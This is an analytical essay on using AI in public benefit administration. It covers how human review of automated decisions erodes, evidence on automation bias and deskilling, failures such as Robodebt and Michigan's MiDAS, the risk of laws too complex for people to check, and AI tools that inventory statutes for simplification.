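Before AI helps decide cases, an agency should test both the AI and its own staff on the same past cases, and have people who know the rules judge both. Ho and colleagues also want agencies to establish whether the person or the machine is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of benefits. The agency should count wrongful refusals as well as overpayments, and sort the errors by the rule involved, because a good average can hide a misread exception. Once the tool is in use, staff should keep checking a random sample of its output,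 as Martin and colleagues propose, along with extra cases with unusual facts.

The agency should also let software approve clear cases, but a caseworker with the time and authority to disagree should review refusals and reductions. States' financial incentives work against this, so the federal government would have to penalise wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. In the Oklahoma case, the software would do all the arithmetic but stop when it reached the sister's $200, and a caseworker would phone the mother to ask what she and the sister had agreed.

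## How people stop checking

That phone call depends on a caseworker having time to make it and still suspecting that the software could be wrong. An agency's promise that a person will check the results can stay in the written procedure for years after the checking stops.

### Degrees of human involvement

People can take part in an automated decision in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | What people do | Which cases they see |
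|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Work through the case, using the AI's answer as one input | All |
| Approving each result | Read a finished decision, then sign or change it | All |
| Reviewing a sample | Check some decisions that software has already made | A few |
| Hearing appeals only | Reconsider decisions that claimants dispute | Those that claimants appeal |
| Setting policy only | Choose the rules and cut-offs | None |

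A human is in the loop only when deciding with advice, as a caseworker does when asking an assistant about a rule, or when approving each result, as Nevada's referees do when they sign rulings that software has drafted. Otherwise, the decision takes effect before anyone looks at it.

Samples and appeals both miss most mistakes. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5,000 wrong, half of them against the claimant. Staff who checked 100 random cases every quarter would see about 20 of them. That would give them a rough error rate, but it wouldn't help the other 4,980 people. If one in ten of the people who lost money appealed, staff would see another 250 mistakes, but no overpayments, because nobody appeals those.

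An agency can also change from one arrangement to another without meaning to. A caseworker might start by working out each benefit herself and comparing her figure with the software's. After a few months of matching figures, she might look at the software's figure first, and later she might sign off on it without working out her own, even though she would still be the one who decides under the agency's procedure.

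### What a real check requires

Suppose the software treats the sister's $200 as a gift and proposes a benefit of $614, but the agency's policy is to treat such money as a loan. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needs:

- time to read the file and phone the mother
- the facts, including the promise to repay, which a summary might have shortened to "other income"
- knowledge that the regulation excludes private loans
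- the authority to change $614 to $704
- no penalty for changing it, such as a manager who counts only how many cases she closes

The mistake can get through if the reviewer lacks expertise, authority or time. An expert with full authority will probably sign if they have only ninety seconds to review the decision, while a new recruit with a free afternoon may not realise there is anything to ask.

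In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) also call for dedicated staff with the time, training and support to overturn an AI's decision. (De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm.) They admit that research doesn't yet show which kinds of human review work best in benefit offices, or what training reviewers need. They also point out that agencies often buy AI to process large numbers of cases efficiently, while proper review takes people and money.

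In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy papers. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stress that officials have discretion. Only seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, and none of those defines it precisely.

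Green also argues that these policies put the blame in the wrong place. Agency leaders and vendors choose the system, but the official who signed the result takes the blame when it goes wrong. That gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but not necessarily to disagree. If an agency asks for a written explanation only when someone overrules the software, agreeing is less work.

### Volume and staff cuts

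Michigan's SNAP tool did 17,500 reviews in three months. If a person spent 30 minutes checking each one, that would take 8,750 hours. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, before any leave, so the state would need about 17 people who did nothing else. Three people could spend just over five minutes on each review, and one person could spend less than two.

The half hour is an assumption, and many files would take less. But Nevada expects a referee to spend 10 to 30 minutes reviewing a draft ruling, even though the referee has already heard the case.

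Staff could instead check only the 1,500 or so reviews in which the tool found potential errors. That would take about 750 hours, or one and a half people's time, which an agency could probably spare. But nobody would look at the other 16,000, where the tool may have missed something. Researchers call this an omission error, in which people do nothing because the system gave no alert. Following wrong advice from the system is a commission error.

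A tool that does the work of 17 people could free them to check its output, but only if the agency keeps them. If the agency cuts their jobs to pay for the tool, nobody will have time to check. Ho and colleagues describe the federal government making mass layoffs while bringing in untested AI to fill the gaps, and cite a June 2025 report that the government had lost 59,000 jobs.

According to earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a machine. A benefit office with a backlog has both. The paper also cites evidence that people rely on machines less when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

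### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time to check a decision may not do so. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban use Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's definition of automation bias: relying too much on an algorithm's advice despite "warning signals" from other sources.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments to test whether people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert, and found that they weren't. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it, and were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, found that participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither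 effect. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful than usual.

Green was much more pessimistic, concluding that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches three times as often as they should have. Judges in several US jurisdictions overruled an algorithm that predicted which defendants were risky, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations didn't reliably help either, and sometimes made people trust a wrong answer more.

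These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with an expert's, so their comparison would show no automation bias even if people trusted both too much. Green's best-known examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, which a judge can't check when making the decision. A caseworker, by contrast, can check whether a loan counts as income. Green does mention one success, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

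Looking up a rule takes effort, so people may skip it if an answer seems right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers and 67 percent of its right ones when it gave no explanation or sources. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so this doesn't mean people generally prefer wrong answers, but it does mean that a reviewer's sense of what sounds right is a poor check on difficult questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trusting a chatbot made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

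### A trial with caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to benefit work, reported in *LLMs in social services*. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers, with about four years' experience on average, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but don't decide claims.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, based on the kinds of mistakes that auditors find in real cases. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that they were right only 53 percent of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others. The results therefore depend less on how good the models of 2025 were.

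Caseworkers got 49 percent of the questions right by themselves and 70 percent with a chatbot's suggestions. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised the score to 57 percent. The best, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, raised it to 76 percent.

The averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers looked separately at the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

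| Share of caseworkers who answered correctly | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium questions | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong chatbot suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions. Most caseworkers knew the answers to those, but many abandoned them because the chatbot suggested something else. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy also fell sharply on medium questions.

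We can estimate from the table how accurate a chatbot has to be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, it would have to be right about 80 percent of the time to match caseworkers working alone. On hard questions, being right one time in six would be enough, because the caseworkers did so badly without it. The same chatbot could therefore help a beginner and make an expert less accurate.

The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without, so they don't seem to have taken extra time to check the suggestions. They also rejected good advice, and on hard questions nearly a third still answered wrongly when shown the correct answer.

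The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so the trial measured what they could spot from memory. A caseworker with the manual open would probably do better. On the other hand, 37 percent of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, and real offices have more distractions than a survey.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a similar chatbot in Los Angeles. Caseworkers gradually used it less, which they could do because it was optional. If software fills in the decision before a caseworker opens the file, she can't stop using it, and she can save effort only by not checking the decision.

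### Deskilling and retirement

Checking also requires someone who knows the rules, and people forget rules they no longer apply. Some of the most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctors work.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, they looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of about a fifth. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall.

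*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

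The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. AI helped these doctors while they used it, but the trial didn't detect any lasting improvement in their own skill. Some of them did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small improvement.

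It's still unclear whether using AI for a few months makes an experienced doctor worse, and nobody seems to have run a similar study on caseworkers. Caseworkers might lose more skill, because a doctor still looks at every image, while a caseworker whose software picks the rule might not open the manual for months. They might also recover faster, because, unlike a doctor who has missed a polyp, they can look up what they forgot, as long as they remember that there is a rule.

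Experts also retire, with or without AI. California's "new guy" had 17 years' service in 2020, and the colleagues he looked up to now have at least 31, if they haven't left. AI can hide the loss of their expertise, because the office keeps issuing decisions after the last person who could have disputed them has left.

Replacing them may get harder too. New staff usually learn on simple cases, and software is likely to take those first. Green cites older research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills.

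Deskilling can make a tool look better. In the Los Angeles trial, chatbots helped most where caseworkers knew least. If an agency measured only how much its tool improved on the performance of unaided staff, the measured improvement would grow as staff forgot the rules.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Three earlier government systems, none of which used a language model, failed after people lost one or more of the things a real check requires.

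Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Under state law, false information counted as fraud only if the claimant gave it knowingly. MiDAS treated mismatches as fraud, although an honest mistake by either side could cause one. It also spread some people's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming.

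The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer in time, it issued a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. An official could have cleared up many of these cases by comparing the records and phoning the employer, but in the fully automated cases no official reviewed the case before the system accused the claimant. Claimants could appeal, though some first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

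The errors surfaced because claimants appealed and sued. The state stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and the 93 percent error rate comes from a review of past cases. More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public. The state refunded money to many people, and in 2024 it finalised a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 of them, or less than $7,000 each on average. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put the state's total liability from lawsuits at $75 million.

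### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, misapplied a rule about timing. The law based working-age benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the agency relied on annual figures from the tax office. The software divided the year's income by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, A$13,000 in all, and calculate a debt from that total.

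Before Robodebt, officials compared the same records, but they used a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak. An official who opened a file could see the annual income and the fortnightly reports, but often not what the person had actually earned in a given fortnight, which was what determined the debt.

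Some people in the government knew about the problem from the start. Departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled against it in several cases. The agency didn't appeal those rulings, but it kept using the method. The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement and found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what they had paid and cancelled the rest. A royal commission examined the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

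The people with the authority to end Robodebt continued it after being told that it was probably unlawful, so better training for frontline staff wouldn't have been enough to stop it.

### Arkansas's home-care formula

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people at home and used their own judgement to set how many hours of care Medicaid would pay for. The state then replaced their judgement with a formula. Nurses still visited and asked a long list of questions, but software used the answers to put each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. The nurses could check the answers but couldn't change the result. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

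The nurses couldn't explain the cuts, and at first neither could anyone else on the state's staff. De Liban's lawsuits forced the state to show how the formula worked, which revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and failed to account properly for diabetes. Both errors came from translating the formula into code, so a nurse could do every assessment perfectly and still not find them.

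In 2018 a state judge struck the formula down because Arkansas hadn't given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling didn't depend on whether the formula was coded correctly, so a faulty one might have survived if the state had announced it properly. Arkansas later switched to a different assessment.

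## The long-term worry that only machines will understand the rules

Arkansas could eventually explain its home-care formula because a person could still work through it line by line. The long-term worry is that no person will be able to do this for some rules.

The argument is that applying rules takes effort, which discourages lawmakers and agencies from writing too many. If AI took over much of that work, they would write more. Eventually a programme would have more rules than anyone could learn, and people could no longer check its decisions or judge whether the law is any good. This could happen even if every caseworker kept her skills and had plenty of time for each case.

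### Who has made the argument

In her Senate testimony, Pahlka said government might end up so complex that algorithms exchange information with each other while people are "out of the loop". She said she wasn't eager to live in a world where only AIs could tell American troops when they may shoot. She believes a rule has to make sense to a person, because special interests tend to capture the ones that don't. But she was talking about using AI to interpret today's rules, and she didn't explain why that would lead to more of them.

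In *Toward Compliance Zero*, the law professor Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will cut the paperwork cost of obeying most regulations almost to zero. He mostly welcomes this, because opponents of a new rule could no longer complain about the cost of compliance. But he also warns that regulators might then write laws "beyond human comprehension", and that companies would use equally complicated software to comply. He wants regulators to keep their rules simple enough for people to understand, even when nothing forces them to.

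Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, focuses more on lawyers' jobs. He says compliance costs restrain regulators' ambitions, and thinks that if AI removes that restraint, new rules could recreate the work that AI had saved. Charlotin (2026), in *The Lump of Law Fallacy*, adds that people who want a rule usually want as much of it as they can get. He says legislators hold back partly because they sense that nobody could comply with more, though he concedes that they pass unworkable laws anyway.

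### A programme with 1,000 possible exceptions

Suppose lawmakers could add 1,000 exceptions to a benefit programme, each of which would spare some group an unfair result. The values of these exceptions are spread evenly from zero to $1 million a year, and lawmakers add one only if it is worth more than it costs to apply. AI then cuts that cost by 90%.

| Invented figures, per year | Before AI | With AI |
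|---|---|---|
| Cost of applying each exception | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Exceptions worth adding | 400 | 940 |
| Total cost of applying them | $240 million | $56.4 million |
| Value left after that cost | $80 million | $441.8 million |
| Possible pairs of exceptions | 79,800 | 441,330 |

Chang's title refers to William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had made England burn more coal. The effect is weaker here, because the agency's total cost still falls by three-quarters. The extra exceptions use up only 15 percent of what it could have saved by keeping the original 400, compared with the 20 to 40 percent that Chang cites as typical for energy. But the number of exceptions more than doubles, so an agency could spend less on administration every year while its rules became steadily harder to understand.

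The pairs matter because exceptions can clash. If one excludes students and another protects parents of young children, someone has to know what happens to a student with a baby. At one minute per pair, a trainee would need about eight months to cover the pairs that exist before AI and three and a half years to cover those that exist with it.

The table leaves out any harm from these clashes. With AI, the 540 extra exceptions are worth $145.8 million a year after the cost of applying them, and they create 361,530 new pairs. The extra exceptions would do more harm than good if the average new pair caused just over $400 of damage a year. In most pairs, the two exceptions would never apply to the same real case. But if they did in one pair out of a hundred, each of those pairs would have to cause about $40,000 of damage a year, on average, to cancel the benefit. A clash that cost 38 families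 $90 a month would cause that much.

### Whether effort holds rules back

The effort of applying exceptions restrains lawmakers only if they feel it. If they noticed just a tenth of the cost of applying an exception, they would treat $600,000 as $60,000 and add 940 exceptions without AI. With AI, they would add only another 54. AI would make little difference because the rules would already be more than the people who apply them could handle.

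Benefit programmes look rather like this. Congress writes most of the rules for SNAP, but the states run it, and since October 2026 they have paid three-quarters of the administrative costs, up from half. The hours that applicants spend answering 211 questions don't appear in anyone's budget. Pahlka (2024) points out that although an agency can't have unlimited priorities, it can have unlimited mandates and must comply with all those accumulated over the decades.

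The difficulty of administering complicated rules does sometimes keep them simple. In March 2020 Congress considered topping up each laid-off worker's unemployment benefit to match their lost wages. Many states' old computers couldn't have calculated that, so Congress added a flat $600 a week for everyone, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work. With better software, Congress might well have passed the more complicated rule.

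Companies can hire lobbyists, so they are more likely than SNAP applicants to make lawmakers notice the burden. If Ohm is right, AI would therefore weaken the restraint most in business regulation and defence contracting, where that restraint is strongest now.

Writing rules takes effort too, and AI could shorten the drafting. Pahlka cites an official estimate that a federal agency needs four years on average to make a rule with public comment. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* discusses how legislators might use AI to write more of the detail themselves, now that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of vague statutes. But the essay notes that Congress has strong political reasons to stay vague and leave hard decisions to others.

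AI may also reduce effort by less than the tenfold cut in the table. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* cites experiments in which AI made people 12 to 32 percent faster at legal tasks, and a later one in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130 percent. With a 130 percent gain, the cost of an exception would fall from $600,000 to about $261,000, and lawmakers would add about 340 exceptions instead of 540. The models in those experiments are now old, so the saving today could be larger.

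It would also be uneven. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain that developers who train a statistical model to perform well on average accept worse results in rare situations. The model may not indicate when it is in one. Lawmakers would probably write the exceptions that help the most people first, so later exceptions would tend to cover fewer people. As the rules accumulated, AI would then have to handle more and more of the rare cases it handles worst.

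Even if AI didn't lead anyone to add a rule, it could reduce the pressure to remove one. If software answered all 211 questions for applicants, they would have little reason to complain about any one of them. Chaudhri and colleagues warn that using computational tools blindly "may entrench inefficiencies rather than reduce them".

### What rule-makers did when compliance got easier

Chang's historical evidence comes from air pollution. As pollution control technology improved and got cheaper, American regulators set stricter standards and covered more pollutants. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 ran to 328 pages and were far more complex than the original 1970 statute. But the technology lowered the cost of cleaning up the air, not the cost of reading the law. Ohm's prediction is only about paperwork, and he explicitly excludes the cost of changing what a company does. The 1990 law also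 dealt with acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which Congress might have tackled anyway.

Tax software is a closer comparison, because it takes over the reading and the arithmetic without changing the tax itself. Lawrence Zelenak, a tax law professor, argued in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) that Congress once avoided calculations too hard for ordinary people to do by hand, and that this limit disappeared once software prepared most returns. The budget law of July 2025 fits his argument, since it created separate temporary deductions for tips, overtime, car loan interest and older taxpayers, each of which shrinks above a certain income. People who use software answer a few more questions to claim these deductions and never see the formulas.

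In 2017, however, Congress made filing simpler for many people by nearly doubling the standard deduction, and most people who had been itemising stopped. Tax software was already widespread by then, so it clearly doesn't stop lawmakers from simplifying when they want to. It's much harder to tell how many complicated provisions they would have dropped if everyone still did their taxes by hand.

A trial court in Hamburg, Germany, has already read a legal duty more broadly because AI could carry it out. LAION, a nonprofit, had listed the web addresses of billions of images, and developers used the list to train AI. Copyright owners can opt out of some such collection, but only in a form that machines can read. Many experts took this to mean a small standard file on the website. As Ohm recounts, the court reasoned that an opt-out in ordinary language could also count, since language models can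 find and understand a site's terms of service.

No team of people could read the terms for billions of images, so such a duty makes sense only if AI does the reading. LAION won the case on another ground, and the court was interpreting one phrase of copyright law, so this is weak evidence of a general trend. But it suggests that judges, as well as legislators, may require more once software can do the work.

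Rules can also multiply without anyone wanting more of them. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how lawmakers amend statutes to close loopholes, which encourages people to find new ones. Suppose AI assistants told thousands of SNAP families that a written loan agreement would help keep a relative's money from counting as income. The agency would soon want a rule defining a genuine agreement. Families would then write their agreements to fit the rule, and the agency would have to amend it.

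### What people could still check

A person can check one decision without learning every rule. The Oklahoma family's SNAP calculation fits in a short table, and the dispute over the sister's $200 depends on a few phrases about loans and gains. An AI system could apply all 940 exceptions in the invented programme and show the caseworker the two that mattered, with the text of each.

She could check those two. But she couldn't tell that the other 938 were irrelevant without knowing what was in them, so she would have to trust the system about them.

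The rules long ago became more than one person can learn, as the California claims processor knew after 17 years. *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2025), published in the MIT Computational Law Report, says that law should help people predict the consequences of their actions, and that today's law is far too complex for anyone to understand fully. Offices cope by dividing up the work, so somebody knows almost any given page of unemployment law, even though no one knows all of it.

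Clashes between rules threaten this arrangement more than volume does. An expert on students and an expert on households can each know their pages perfectly and still not know what happens when both sets of rules apply. An agency can hire more experts as the pages increase, but it can't hire one for each of 441,330 pairs. The worry would come true if officials routinely applied some part of the law that no one could explain without asking the machine.

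Judging whether a law is good is different from checking a decision. Most voters never read statutes, and they can still judge a programme by how many people it refuses or how long decisions take. However, results arrive late. Robodebt, for example, ran for four years. Once people know a programme is harming them, someone still has to find the rule responsible before the legislature can fix it.

### The case for complicated law

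The invented table also shows a benefit from complexity. Once AI has made exceptions cheap to apply, keeping only the original 400 would leave a net value of $296 million a year. Going to 940 raises that by about half, because hundreds of groups that the simpler rules treated badly get a fairer result. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, worked out the general case in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995). A detailed rule can treat different situations differently, but people have to spend more to learn it and officials have to spend more to apply it. The right amount of detail depends on those costs, so if AI lowers them, the best law will be more complicated than the law we have now.

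In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that lawmakers would set a broad goal and machines would turn it into a specific instruction, or "microdirective", for each person in each situation. For example, a display could show a driver the speed limit for her stretch of road at that moment, so she wouldn't have to work out what speed was reasonable in the rain. She would find this law easier to follow than today's, even though nobody could write out everything it contained.

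In SNAP, the goal might be that every family can afford enough food. The machine could then ignore whether the sister's $200 was a loan or a gift. It might estimate how likely the family was to repay the money and set the benefit at, say, $668. That could easily be fairer than either $704 or $614. But the mother couldn't appeal by arguing that the office had misread the word "loan", because the result wouldn't depend on any word. Lawmakers would also have to agree on the goal, which they often can't.

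### The demand that law be public and clear

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had set out the main objection half a century earlier. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he listed eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law at all. These include keeping the rules secret, making them impossible to understand, changing them so often that people can't plan around them, and announcing one set of rules but enforcing something else. Fuller thought these failures were more than inefficiencies, because a government that expects obedience owes people rules they can know in advance.

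The display in the car does well on some of these points, since it gives the driver a clear instruction in time to obey it. It does badly on others, since the limit might change every few minutes and she couldn't tell whether the number served the lawmakers' goal or came from a software fault.

It matters that people can read the law, even though hardly anyone does. Fuller thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred studied the ones that applied to their work, because other people follow the example of those who know. Publication also lets people criticise a law. By this standard, 7,119 pages of unemployment rules are bad but not hopeless, because each page has a few readers who can object to it. Rules that only a machine could follow would be worse, because they would have no such readers.

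Keeping the law readable also has a downside. If lawmakers cut the invented programme back to 400 exceptions so that people could understand it, 540 groups would get a worse result, and they could reasonably ask why they should lose out for the sake of everyone else's understanding. A fixed limit on the number of exceptions would therefore be too crude. A better test would be whether someone outside the agency can explain what each exception does and how it interacts with the others.

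### Claimants with their own assistants

If agencies use AI to apply complicated rules, claimants can use it to challenge the decisions. According to Chang, low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. He calculates that if AI cut the labour in a tenant's case by 80 percent, a legal aid clinic could represent five clients for the cost of one.

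A good assistant could tell the Oklahoma mother that the SNAP regulation excludes private loans, quote the phrase, and suggest that she and her sister write down what they had agreed. She could then repeat the rule to an official or explain it to a neighbour. In a programme with 940 exceptions, the assistant might instead tell her that she was owed another $31 because of how six of them combined. She could pass that on to the agency, but she wouldn't understand it, so she would depend on her own software as well as the agency's.

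That is still better than depending on the agency's software alone. Two systems used by opposing sides should catch some of each other's mistakes. They would catch fewer if both ran on the same model, because they might misread a rule in the same way.

On Lawfare's podcast, Justin Curl warned that when both sides in a legal dispute use AI, the amount of work each side does "could essentially just go up". A claimant's AI assistant might write a thirty-page appeal and the agency's system might reply with forty pages, so a referee would have to read all seventy or rely on a summary. People without a good AI assistant would fall behind. Chang expects that those with poor internet access or limited English could end up relatively worse off even as legal help became cheaper overall.

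Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider the same contest between whole states and their citizens. They argue that free societies depend on a rough balance of power between the two, and that AI as capable as human experts could tip that balance either way. A government that used AI in place of its officials' judgment could watch and control people much more closely. If citizens and companies had the better AI, the government might lose its ability to govern. The argument is theoretical and concerns very advanced systems, but ordinary software could produce a small version of either problem in SNAP. An agency might review every household every month while families had no help, or families' AI assistants might adapt to new rules faster than the agency could write them.

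Even with better assistants on both sides, someone has to settle their disagreements. If the agency's system treats the $200 as a gift and the mother's assistant treats it as a loan, a hearing official can read the paragraph on loans and question the sister. But if the two systems differ on how six exceptions combine, and no person can work it out, the official will have to rely on a third system.

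## Using AI to cut the rules instead

If the programme didn't have six exceptions, nobody would need a third system to work out how they combine. AI can also search accumulated rules and list the ones people might repeal, merge or rewrite. People then decide what to change, and if they shorten the rules enough, caseworkers and claimants can follow them without a machine.

The first difficulty is that governments often don't know what rules they have. In 1982, US Justice Department lawyers spent two years counting federal crimes and could only guess that there were about 3,000. In 2024, San Francisco voters approved a measure to simplify the city's boards and commissions, but the city had no central list of them. According to Stanford HAI and RegLab's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025), the city's municipal code and resolutions run to 16 million words.

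### How Stanford's search tool works

Stanford RegLab, a university group that works with government agencies, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to make such lists. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how it works:

1. Software splits a legal code into chunks of about 1,000 words and records where each one belongs in the code.
2. It adds the context that each chunk needs, such as definitions from other sections and the opening words of a list.
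3. A user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria.
4. A keyword filter removes provisions that are very unlikely to match. The user can skip this step and search everything.
5. A language model reads each remaining provision, decides whether it meets the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts details such as who must send a report.

The added context matters because statutes often break one sentence into many numbered pieces. One paragraph of US foreign relations law begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" but contains no instruction about what to do with them. It describes part of a plan the President must send to Congress, but the words that establish this appear several lines earlier.

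Unlike a retrieval assistant, STARA reads every provision that passes the filter, which is slower but much better suited to making a complete list.

### How well it works

The developers tested the tool on three searches for which people had already made partial lists.

| Search | Already known | Known ones found | New ones found | Results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 99.5% | 5,365 | 96% |
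| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 99.8% | 514 | 98% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 33 | 94% |

The last column is based on 50 results per search that the researchers checked by hand, so the true figures could be several points lower. The share of known provisions found may also be too high. Earlier researchers used keywords to compile some of these lists, and the tool uses keywords too, so both could have missed the same oddly worded provisions.

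In San Francisco, two city employees searched part of the code for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions in that part, and the other found 30. Surani and colleagues estimate that a full search by hand would take 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. The tool took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing, not counting the time lawyers need to check its results.

Unemployment law was harder. Federal lawyers spend more than six months each year comparing the states' unemployment laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned that comparison into a test for AI. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions from the test to STARA, which got 83 percent right. Westlaw's commercial tool got 58 percent right, and LexisNexis's got 64 percent.

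Some of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually the lawyers' mistakes. For example, the lawyers had listed ten states with laws for helping unemployed people start businesses, and STARA found five more. Correcting such omissions raised its score to 92 percent. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the fair comparison uses STARA's uncorrected score of 83 percent. Even at 92 percent, STARA got about 130 answers wrong, partly because it still misread exceptions.

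That error rate would be alarming if the tool were deciding claims, but it matters less when the tool is listing rules to cut. If it misses an outdated rule, the rule stays in force, as it would have anyway. If it lists a useful rule by mistake, someone can take it off the list. Useful rules are at risk when officials delete everything on the list without reading it.

The tool also can't find rules in documents it doesn't search. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists federal statutes and regulations, the statutes of all 50 states and San Francisco's code, but not agency manuals, guidance or contract templates, which can contain the strictest versions of a rule. A search of statutes wouldn't have found the Air Force's service bus requirement.

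### What governments did with the lists

In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford team searched 500 million words of state statutes for reports that agencies must write and found 47,305 possible requirements. The tool found 92 percent of the reports in California's own register that it should have found. A broader search found 97 percent, but it returned more than 14,000 possible reports for California instead of about 3,800, and staff would have had to sort through them all.

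Finding a requirement is a long way from repealing it, and the four governments that worked with RegLab have got to different stages.

San Francisco has gone furthest in using AI to cut rules. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) credits the project with legislation that "streamlined over a third" of the city's reporting requirements. Streamlining can mean merging two reports or writing one less often, so these requirements were not necessarily repealed.

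In Maryland, the search found 1,330 requirements. Staff at four agencies reviewed their own agencies' requirements and marked nearly 20 percent for removal or merging, though these are only proposals. Jonny Dorsey, the state's service secretary, told Stanford RegLab that the state now has "a full accounting of what agencies are asked to produce".

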